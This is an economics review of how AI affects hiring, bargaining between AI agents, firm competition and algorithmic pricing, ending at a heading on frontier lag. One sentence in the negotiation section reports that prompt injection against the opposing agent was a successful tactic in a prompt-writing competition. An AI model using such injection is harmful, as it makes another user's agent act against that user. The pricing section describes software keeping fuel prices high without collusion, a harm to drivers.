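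In the simulation, average pay fell by 5% and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent any time on letters. Employers gained slightly, because lower pay more than made up for hiring less able people. The total loss was only about 1%, so the main effect was to move jobs from stronger workers to weaker ones. Abbas Nejad and colleagues, using a different model, estimate an efficiency loss of up to 0.8%.

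The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on who gets hired. Real letters kept some of their value, and the simulated employers couldn't interview or test applicants to make up for the loss. It also leaves out any help AI gives workers on the job, which could make hiring a weaker programmer less harmful to the employer.

In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in pay, in the months after the tool's launch. The shift in the simulation could still have happened, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. Cui and colleagues didn't estimate workers' abilities, so their results can't show whether it did.

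### What employers look at instead

As cover letters lost value, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on past work. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the launch, though the link with job offers didn't change. This favours established workers over newcomers, who may be excellent but have no reviews. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the platform also rose, from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards.

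Public information about workers, including their reputation, is a poor substitute for a good cover letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that it explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters had helped to reveal. The loss of informative letters could matter more for school leavers and university applicants, who have little or no work history to show.

Employers could learn more from interviews and tests, but these take time, and there are more applicants to get through. The average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. The number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17, so a typical application became less likely to be considered seriously. AI may not explain the whole increase in applications. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump when the platform launched its AI tool, though the platform limits how many applications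 each worker can send. They cite a 45% rise in applications on LinkedIn in a year, which many observers attribute mainly to AI.

Employers can also change what they test. In Qiu and colleagues' model, strong AI draws everyone into routine work, but a test can still separate applicants if it rewards creative work that AI doesn't do for them. They add that AI may help people get better at such work. Tests would then permanently stop separating applicants only if AI improved faster than it raised people's own creative abilities. This result is theoretical, and it is an open question which will improve faster.

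A harder test isn't always worth the effort, however. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives an example in which a demanding selection process picks the same people as a ranking based on traits the employer can already see. Dropping the demanding process there would save everyone effort without changing who gets selected.

Employers' use of AI also affects applicants. Research by Wiles and Horton, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), found that when employers on a similar platform received AI-written drafts of their job posts, they advertised more jobs but described them less informatively. The number of hires didn't rise. Applicants then have less information for deciding which jobs suit them and for tailoring their letters.

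If employers also use AI to read applications, differences between AI systems could matter again. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality. Two equally good applicants could then have different chances because one used a model that the employer's system favors.

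## When AI agents bargain with each other, does the stronger model win?

Suppose a seller would accept any price above $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. The $40 difference is the surplus, the total gain from trading. A price of $70 gives the seller $30 of it and the buyer $10. If they don't agree on a price, neither gains anything.

An AI agent that bargains well can get its user a better price, but the other side then loses exactly what the user gains. It can also increase the total gain from trade by closing a deal that a weaker agent would have missed, or by finding terms that suit both sides better, such as a lower price for same-day pickup. If both sides get equally good agents, the price should return to about where it was, while the extra deals and better terms should remain.

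### Project Deal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had unequal agents trade its employees' belongings. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in December 2025 with 69 participants from the San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt, its written instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel, and their users couldn't intervene.

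Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market would count only after they took a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

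Stronger agents got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

These estimates also suggest that the effects nearly cancel when both sides upgrade. If a seller and a buyer both switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's upgrade adds $2.68 to the price and the buyer's takes off $2.45, so the price rises by 23 cents, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate. The calculation assumes, as Anthropic's statistical model does, that the two effects can be added together. The difference form of the contest function works the same way.

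The raw average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals covered different goods. Anthropic acknowledges that even the estimates for identical items may be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

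Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in five or six. But these extra deals may not have increased the total surplus, since an Opus agent may have bought a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought. If better agents found additional trades, all-Opus markets should have had more deals in total. The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. This is only weak evidence that the extra deals came at other participants' expense, because one of those three markets was also all-Opus.

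People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results after seeing the results of all the markets. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the survey could have missed a modest preference. If people in real markets don't notice either, they have little reason to upgrade, and rivals may take longer to reach parity.

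Users' instructions mattered much less than the model. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Participants chose their own instructions, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models.

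The participants were all volunteers from one company, dealing with colleagues and spending money the company gave them. One asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler, and another for one that talked like an exasperated cowboy. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder, which could widen or narrow the gap between models. Both models came from the same developer.

### How capability changes the size of the surplus

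Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The payment divides the profit between them, and the quantity determines how much profit there is, because the buyer can't resell units that nobody wants. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

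When both sides used the same model, the three companies' flagship models captured 98.9% of the largest possible surplus, their mid-tier models 96.4%, and their baseline models, a generation older, 91.0%. The baseline models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their prompts told them to refuse such deals. The flagship models never did so in these negotiations. Two older models that don't work through a problem before answering made nearly all the mistakes.

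This kind of improvement remains when both sides upgrade to the same model. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the buyer got roughly $34 and the seller $51 out of every $100 of possible surplus. With the much stronger GPT-5.2 on both sides, the buyer's share rose to about $37 and the seller's to about $61.

The gain, however, depends on delay doing little to reduce the value of a deal. Flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree and baseline models 2.75. When Liang and Xu treated each extra round as a loss of value, both groups got about 65% of the possible surplus. A round between two agents takes seconds, so the figures without this penalty are probably closer to what most users would see. They would overstate the gain for a firm whose managers have to approve every offer.

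### Who gets the larger share

Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini to see what happens when one side has a better model from the same developer. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

A buyer who upgraded alone raised her share from 41.9% to 52.3%. When the seller upgraded too, her share fell to 37.9%, slightly less than she started with. The stronger model did better in either role. As a seller, it did so partly by holding out longer, taking 0.43 more rounds to settle than GPT-5-mini.

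Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar gaps among nine older models that haggled only over the price of cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, prices were 1–2% higher when a weaker model replaced it as the buyer and 7–14% lower when a weaker model replaced it as the seller. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because her costs stay the same. If her costs are $80 and she gets $90 instead of $100, she loses 10% of her revenue but half of her profit.

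The larger effect on the seller's side may be specific to that experiment, in which the buyer always made the first offer and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. In Project Deal, the buyer's model mattered almost as much as the seller's. Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, and the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded the opposite, that bargaining ability doesn't improve with better models. Their agents negotiated over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. But Shah and colleagues tested only four small OpenAI models,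 each against a copy of itself. Such matches can reveal poor bargaining but not whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one.

Matches between developers were less predictable. Liang and Xu had the three flagship models bargain with one another in both roles, and found large differences in the share that each obtained:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% | 57% |
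| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% | 44% |

The models bargained differently. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max, when selling, mostly responded with modest mark-ups on its costs. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus. The ranking of the three developers' models stayed broadly the same when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, so persuasive language can't fully explain it. In Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, by contrast, sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similarly two models behaved.

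Liang and Xu conclude that a developer's bargaining style can outweigh capability, but they didn't test this directly by pairing a weak model from one developer with a strong model from another. All three models in the table were flagships, and each came within two percentage points of the maximum surplus when it bargained with itself. Swapping the roles of two flagships changed the buyer's share by 7–18 points, compared with 17 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Rivals whose models are about equally good in general can therefore still be far from parity in bargaining.

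### Patience

The discount factors in the prompt had the largest effect on the split. Liang and Xu used them to tell both agents how patient each side was. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a dollar agreed one round later is worth 90 cents, while a factor of 0.4 makes it worth 40 cents.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why patience brings a larger share. Suppose two sides take turns proposing how to split a surplus of 1, and the buyer goes first. Let x be the share she keeps when she proposes, and y the share the seller keeps when he proposes. She has to offer him at least as much as he would get by refusing and making his own proposal a round later, which is worth δ_S·y to him. She has no reason to offer more. The same reasoning applies when he proposes, so

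1 − x = δ_S·y and 1 − y = δ_B·x,

which gives

x = (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B·δ_S).

If the buyer's factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer gets 94%. If the factors are swapped, she gets 16%. If both factors are 0.9, she gets 53%, slightly more than half because she proposes first.

Real models only partly followed the theory. When each bargained with itself, the average buyer got 71% with the advantage in patience and 40% with the disadvantage. The theoretical benchmark, which also allows for the buyer's private knowledge of demand, predicted 91% and 13%. Liang and Xu's experimental factors together explain only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. They calculate that patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation and the capability tier for 8%. The change in patience, from 0.9 to 0.4, was also large, and a narrower range would have had a smaller effect.

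A user can write any discount factor into the prompt, whatever her true one is, but claiming more patience isn't always better. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, when the prompt stated it accurately, but five did better as buyers when the prompt understated it. Liang and Xu varied one side's factor while holding the other's fixed, so they didn't test what happens when both sides choose strategically. In Rubinstein's formula, at least, a buyer who raises her factor to 0.9 loses most of her advantage if the seller does the same.

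These results seem to conflict with Project Deal, where the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the two experiments used different kinds of instructions. A request to haggle hard, as in Project Deal, affects an agent's manner, which the other agent can ignore. The discount factor changed how much each agent stood to gain by waiting, and both agents knew it. In both experiments, the stronger of two models from the same developer got better terms. The disagreement over capability concerns models from different developers, which Anthropic didn't test in Project Deal.

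### The same model with different prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing parity. The researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu report that a later version covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

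The agents all used the same model, but their prompts affected the results. Agents with warmer prompts, which emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often. When they did reach a deal, they got less from it than colder agents did, while agents with more dominant prompts got more. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents still gained more overall because they failed to reach a deal less often. Vaccaro and colleagues measured these traits in prompts that people had written freely, so the apparent effect of warmth may partly reflect other features of a good prompt.

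Some successful methods had little to do with traditional negotiation, including telling the agent to reason step by step before it replied and prompt injection, which is putting text in a message to make the other agent act against its user's interests. The winning prompt combined standard advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI.

These competitors had a practice environment and several days to refine their final prompts, whereas Project Deal's participants had a short chat. That may be why prompts mattered more in the competition. The importance of prompts also suggests that the advantage is fairly easy to copy. A rival who obtains the winning prompt can use it the same day, and a company that sells agents can include it in every customer's agent.

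A user's own contribution may be harder to copy. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for agents that bargained over cars on their behalf. Everyone used the same model, but the results still varied more than when people bargained with each other directly, according to a summary of the experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025).

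Gender and personality helped explain who did well, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns reversed those found when people negotiate for themselves. Imas and colleagues call the underlying skill "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its user wants. According to notes on Imas's talk about *Agentic Interactions*, poor prompts set rigid limits such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones gave a rich set of instructions.

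A shared agent can therefore widen the gap between people. A skilled haggler may lose his advantage to a poor one who writes the agent clearer instructions.

### What remains to compete over at parity

Even with a better model and better prompts, an agent still depends on what it knows about its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short of the best possible outcome mainly because agents knew too little about their users, rather than because they traded badly. An agent with access to years of its user's purchases and messages would presumably do better, even if everyone else had the same model.

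Much of that gain would be uncontested, because a reader who gets a book she likes more takes nothing from the others unless they want the same one. But when agents bargain over price, telling the buyer's agent more can hurt the buyer. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents with a large budget settled too early, and some revealed the budget to the seller and then paid more than the list price.

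Knowing the other side's priorities does not always help an agent negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had the list, buyers did better and sellers did worse than when nobody had it. The informed agents understood the other side's priorities but tended to accommodate them without demanding enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what either side valued.

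Cosentino and colleagues used two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models may make better use of private information about customers or suppliers. If they do, that information would become more valuable as models improve, because a rival can buy the same model but not the same records.

A user's alternatives also matter, but Liang and Xu gave neither side anyone else to deal with. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Even if all the agents were equally good, a seller with three interested buyers would still tend to get a better price than a seller with one, and a firm with cash in the bank could wait longer than a firm that has to pay wages on Friday.

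## Does the spread of AI even out companies or widen the gaps between them?

When two bargaining agents run on the same model, the one with better records or more cash behind it can still get the better deal. The same may be true of whole companies. Access to the same AI might make them more alike, but it could widen the gaps between them if AI is worth more to companies that already have better data, staff or customers.

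### A tool that everyone can buy

Under a standard test in strategy research, a resource can keep a company ahead of its rivals only if it is valuable, rare and hard to imitate. An oven is valuable to a bakery, but any other bakery can buy one. A secret recipe is valuable and rare, but it gives only a temporary lead if a rival can work it out by tasting the bread.

David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney apply this test to AI in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*. They conclude that AI is valuable but neither rare nor hard to imitate. The richest companies can train the largest models, but models with 7 billion parameters already match earlier ones with 70 billion. Methods also spread as researchers publish and engineers change employers. Wingate and his co-authors consider private data the best protection, but they expect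 that protection to weaken as general models need less data to learn a new task.

Nicholas Carr made a similar argument about computers in "IT Doesn't Matter", a 2003 article in Harvard Business Review. As Sedgh Bina and Stern summarise it, a technology stops being a strategic advantage and becomes a utility once everyone has it.

The claim about access looks right so far. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, nearly 90% said their organisations used generative AI to some extent, and most respondents used models from several developers, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*.

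Wingate, Burns and Barney don't expect companies to become identical. They use the term "residual heterogeneity" for whatever a company can do beyond what is accessible to everyone else. For example, if several start-ups offer cheap AI therapists built on similar models, the therapists will perform about equally well, and the start-up with the best referral network may win.

The article advises companies to rely mainly on human creativity, on the grounds that AI is poor at going beyond its training data. That part of the article, which uses GPT-4 as an example of a new model, has dated badly. If AI can also supply original ideas, rivals can buy those too. That would support the claim that AI won't set a company apart, but undermine the advice to rely on creativity instead.

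Their answer on private data is also incomplete because it covers only the data a model needs to learn a task, such as writing a loan assessment. A bank also needs to know whether a particular customer repaid her last loan, and a rival bank can't get that record by adopting a better model.

### What companies combine with AI

In an article with Martin Reeves of the BCG Henderson Institute, Barney argues that AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to confer one. They make an exception for a company with an advantage that rivals can't use AI to replicate, which may get more value from that advantage by using AI itself. Economists call such advantages complementary assets because they and the technology are worth more together than apart.

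Differences in size alone can cause AI to widen the gaps between companies. Suppose AI saves any company 10% of its costs, but reorganising work around it takes $200,000 a year. A company with costs of $10 million would save $1 million, so it adopts AI. A company with costs of $1 million would save only $100,000, so it doesn't. If the cost of reorganising falls to $50,000 a year, both adopt it, though the larger company still gains more in dollars.

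Companies also have to find out where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups given this information found 44% more uses for AI. The result supports both sides of the debate. Firms with the same tools had been missing many uses, so they could differ widely in what they gained. But a little information revealed more uses, which suggests that rivals can copy at least some of this knowledge quickly.

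Rivals may take longer to match a company's good management and skilled staff than its AI. *Mind the Gap*, which compares Europe and the United States, reports that AI adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* covers 15 OECD countries and reports that AI users tend to be more productive than other firms. But part of their lead reflects better skills and earlier investment in digital technology, so a rival that buys only the AI is unlikely to close the whole gap.

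### The record of earlier computers

Companies could buy computers and software almost anywhere by the early 2000s, yet their productivity grew further apart. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) found that output per hour at the most productive manufacturing firms in OECD countries grew by 2.8% a year between 2001 and 2013, compared with 0.6% at the rest. At those rates, a leading firm that produced twice as much per hour as an ordinary one in 2001 would have produced about 2.6 times as much by 2013.

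The chapter *The best versus the rest* defines leading firms as the top 5% of each industry, chosen afresh each year, so the widening gap doesn't show that the same firms stayed ahead. The gap widened more in computer-related services such as programming and data storage, where leading firms also gained market share and the top 2% pulled away from the rest of the top 5%.

One explanation for the widening gap is that digital technology let the best firms serve a global market, as in Rosen's account of superstars. Another is that useful methods spread more slowly, because using the technology well took know-how that people learn mostly through practice. Average productivity grew less in the industries where the gap widened most, which suggests that slower diffusion played at least some part. If the leaders had simply moved ahead faster, productivity in those industries should have grown more.

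Government policy also mattered. The gap widened most in sectors where governments had done least to open markets to competition. By the chapter's rough estimate, faster reform in retail and professional services might have reduced the increase by up to half.

Some firms used computers far better than others did, and the gap between them grew. This doesn't refute Carr's claim that computers would stop giving their owners an advantage, but it counts against the further conclusion that a technology available to everyone makes companies more equal.

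### Workers with the same assistant

Studies of individual workers have found that AI can either narrow or widen the gaps between them. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant based on a GPT model helped technical support agents resolve more problems per hour, with larger gains for less skilled and less experienced agents.

*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the study covered 5,179 agents and found no significant benefit for the most skilled or experienced. The text of the conversations suggested that weaker agents had begun to communicate more like stronger ones. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action*, which reports a separate experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top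 performers work.

A trial among business owners in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs and gave a random group of them a business assistant powered by GPT-4. They detected no average effect, but owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse. If two owners made $200 and $100 a month, changes of that size would leave them with $230 and $92, so the gap would grow from $100 to $138.

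Otis and colleagues found that strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. This may explain the contrast with technical support, where an agent has one customer's problem to solve and an experienced colleague often already knows the answer. A shop owner may get five reasonable suggestions and has to judge which one suits her shop. AI seems more likely to help weaker workers catch up when it also supplies the judgment they lack.

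In programming, the answer depends on whether researchers measure AI use or productivity. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became clearly more productive.

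Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, grouped developers by how active they were before adopting AI, rather than by experience. They counted commits, which are saved batches of changes to a program. After developers adopted agents that write code alongside them, the least active quarter, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, increased their commits by 217%, and the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7, increased theirs by 62%. These increases bring the averages to about 1.3 and 33.5, so the ratio between the groups halves while the difference grows from about 20 commits a week to 32. As with the two contest functions, whether the weaker side has caught up depends on whether ratios or differences decide the result.

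Even when AI clearly narrows the performance gaps between workers, it may not narrow the gaps between their employers. If an AI assistant learns from one company's best workers, it can bring that company's novices closer to its experts while the company moves further ahead of a rival with no such experts.

### Profits and market share

Surveys disagree on how many companies use AI. OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms used it in 2025, across the member countries with data. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau figure of about 18% around the end of that year. But when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, they found that 69% of firms used it. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026)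 warns that different measures of AI activity capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

More than 80% of the firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no impact from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 executives, found gains that varied by sector. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms that had integrated AI more broadly also performed better. This doesn't show that AI caused the better performance, since well-run firms may adopt more of it.

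Use of AI has become more unequal among OpenAI's business customers. Capelouto (2026) reported in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* that the tenth of firms that used AI most generated 2.6 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) per user as the median firm in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, compared this to the early internet, when slower firms caught up once the benefits were clear. He also acknowledged that heavy use doesn't necessarily mean high productivity.

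The best evidence on whether AI helps large firms extend their lead over smaller ones comes from Firooz and colleagues. They measured how quickly nearly 90 US industries were adopting AI by the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills, then compared this with changes in sales and markups (prices relative to production costs). The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share of AI job advertisements.

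| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Average markup | about +5% | about +4% |

In the earlier period, the largest firm gained much more ground in industries that adopted AI faster. In the later period, that link disappeared, and sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a change. The link between AI adoption and markups persisted, although it was statistically weaker in the earlier period.

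These are correlations. The sales data come from Compustat, which covers mostly listed companies, so they may leave out small private firms that gained or lost market share. Job advertisements also don't reveal when a firm just buys its staff an AI subscription.

Firooz and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Cheaper AI helps the large firms that already use it, but it also leads smaller firms to adopt it, and these effects work in opposite directions. In an invented example, one large firm has 40% of a market and six small firms have 10% each. AI makes a firm's offer 50% more attractive, and customers divide among the firms in proportion to how attractive their offers are. If only the large firm has AI, its share rises to 50%. Once three small firms have it too, the large firm's share falls to 44%, and when all six do, it returns to 40%.

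In the full model, concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI, then falls. Since US adoption is about 18%, Firooz and colleagues expect further diffusion to reduce concentration. They find the same pattern when firms can improve AI with their own data, which counts against the view that private data must keep widening large firms' lead.

The forecast is uncertain. Adoption estimates range from 18% to 69%, so it is hard to say where the economy stands relative to a peak at 15% adoption. The model also compares economies in a steady state, so it leaves out any lead a firm could build by adopting early and reinvesting its profits.

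### Where the gains go when everyone adopts

Suppose two print shops each spend $40 per job, and competition keeps the price at $50. One uses AI to cut its costs to $30 and makes $20 per job instead of $10. When the other does the same, each can win customers by charging less, until the price falls to $40. Both shops then make $10 per job again, and customers save $10 per job. Real firms may keep part of such savings, judging by the markups that Firooz and colleagues measured. In their model, cheaper AI lowers costs and lets firms that use it charge higher markups.

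Software makes it possible to follow a gain from the worker's keyboard to the customer. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Coding activity rose far more than finished software did:

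| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for releases leaves out agents that work unsupervised, because they can't publish a release themselves.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and publish the code. Suppose a release takes ten days, including three and a half days of writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the release takes 7.75 days, and a team can release 29% more. Even instant coding would allow only 54% more. Tools that also speed up reviewing and testing would raise that limit. Demirer and colleagues found that newer agents already help at later stages.

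New releases on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about flat, so the average new app received about half as many ratings or fewer. Downloads of new apps didn't rise on Google Play either, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing a decline that began before coding agents arrived.

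One would expect this if developers compete for a fixed amount of users' time. But Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, which they take as evidence that the new apps didn't suit users better. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, for example, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. More apps than before may therefore have found a small audience.

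The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A warehouse that builds a better stock-control program may cut its costs without adding any downloads. Updates that improve existing apps don't count as new apps either.

### When parity raises profits

Competing petrol stations in Germany made more money when they adopted similar pricing software, and drivers paid more as a result. The software, which sets prices automatically, became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that it raised margins (the difference between a station's price and its costs) only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

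Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that margins in those small markets rose almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted algorithmic pricing. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3% of the price.

The likely mechanism is that software that quickly matches rivals' prices makes price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €50 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and attracts most of its rival's customers, so it sells 900 litres at a margin of 9 cents and earns €81. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €45 an hour until prices recover, say 12 hours later. If the rival takes three hours to react, the first station gains €93 and then loses €60, so the cut is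 profitable. If the rival's software reacts in five minutes, the station gains less than €3 before losing the same €60. Both stations then do better by keeping their prices high, even without an agreement.

A station with the software can still profit by undercutting a slow rival, which may be why margins didn't rise where only some stations had adopted it. The pricing data fit this explanation. Where all stations had adopted it, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

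The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

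Stations that adopted the software may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers estimated its effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it, rather than from the station's own decision. That works only if brands didn't make other changes that raised margins at the same time. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version, Assad put the increase in margins at 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted.

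Higher margins alone wouldn't prove that the software weakened competition, since it might just have been better at charging more when drivers were willing to pay more. But stations without local competitors didn't gain, as they should have if that were the explanation. It is unclear from theory whether the same would happen elsewhere. Clark and Ershov note that pricing algorithms can strengthen or weaken competition, depending on how they learn and which combination of them rivals use. German petrol stations are also unusually easy to monitor because they have to disclose their prices.

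It is also unclear whether rival stations used the same program. If they did, its supplier could have coordinated their prices using data from all of them, as plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits accused the rental-software company RealPage of doing for landlords. If they used different programs, each may have learned separately that price cuts are unprofitable. The second case would be harder for competition authorities to deal with, because the law in most countries targets communication between rivals, and Clark and Ershov point out that programs can keep prices high without it.

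## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading AI models?

Rivals can all pay for the same leading model, but many use a cheaper one or run an open-weight model themselves. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. This delay is an example of frontier lag, the time by which a developer, country or class of models trails the most capable models.

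If free models lag the best closed model by six months, a firm that pays for the closed model can expect rivals using free ones to match its current capability in about six months. The firm can upgrade in the meantime, so it may stay six months ahead for as long as it keeps paying. It loses its advantage only if the lag disappears or the extra capability stops mattering.

### How researchers measure the lag

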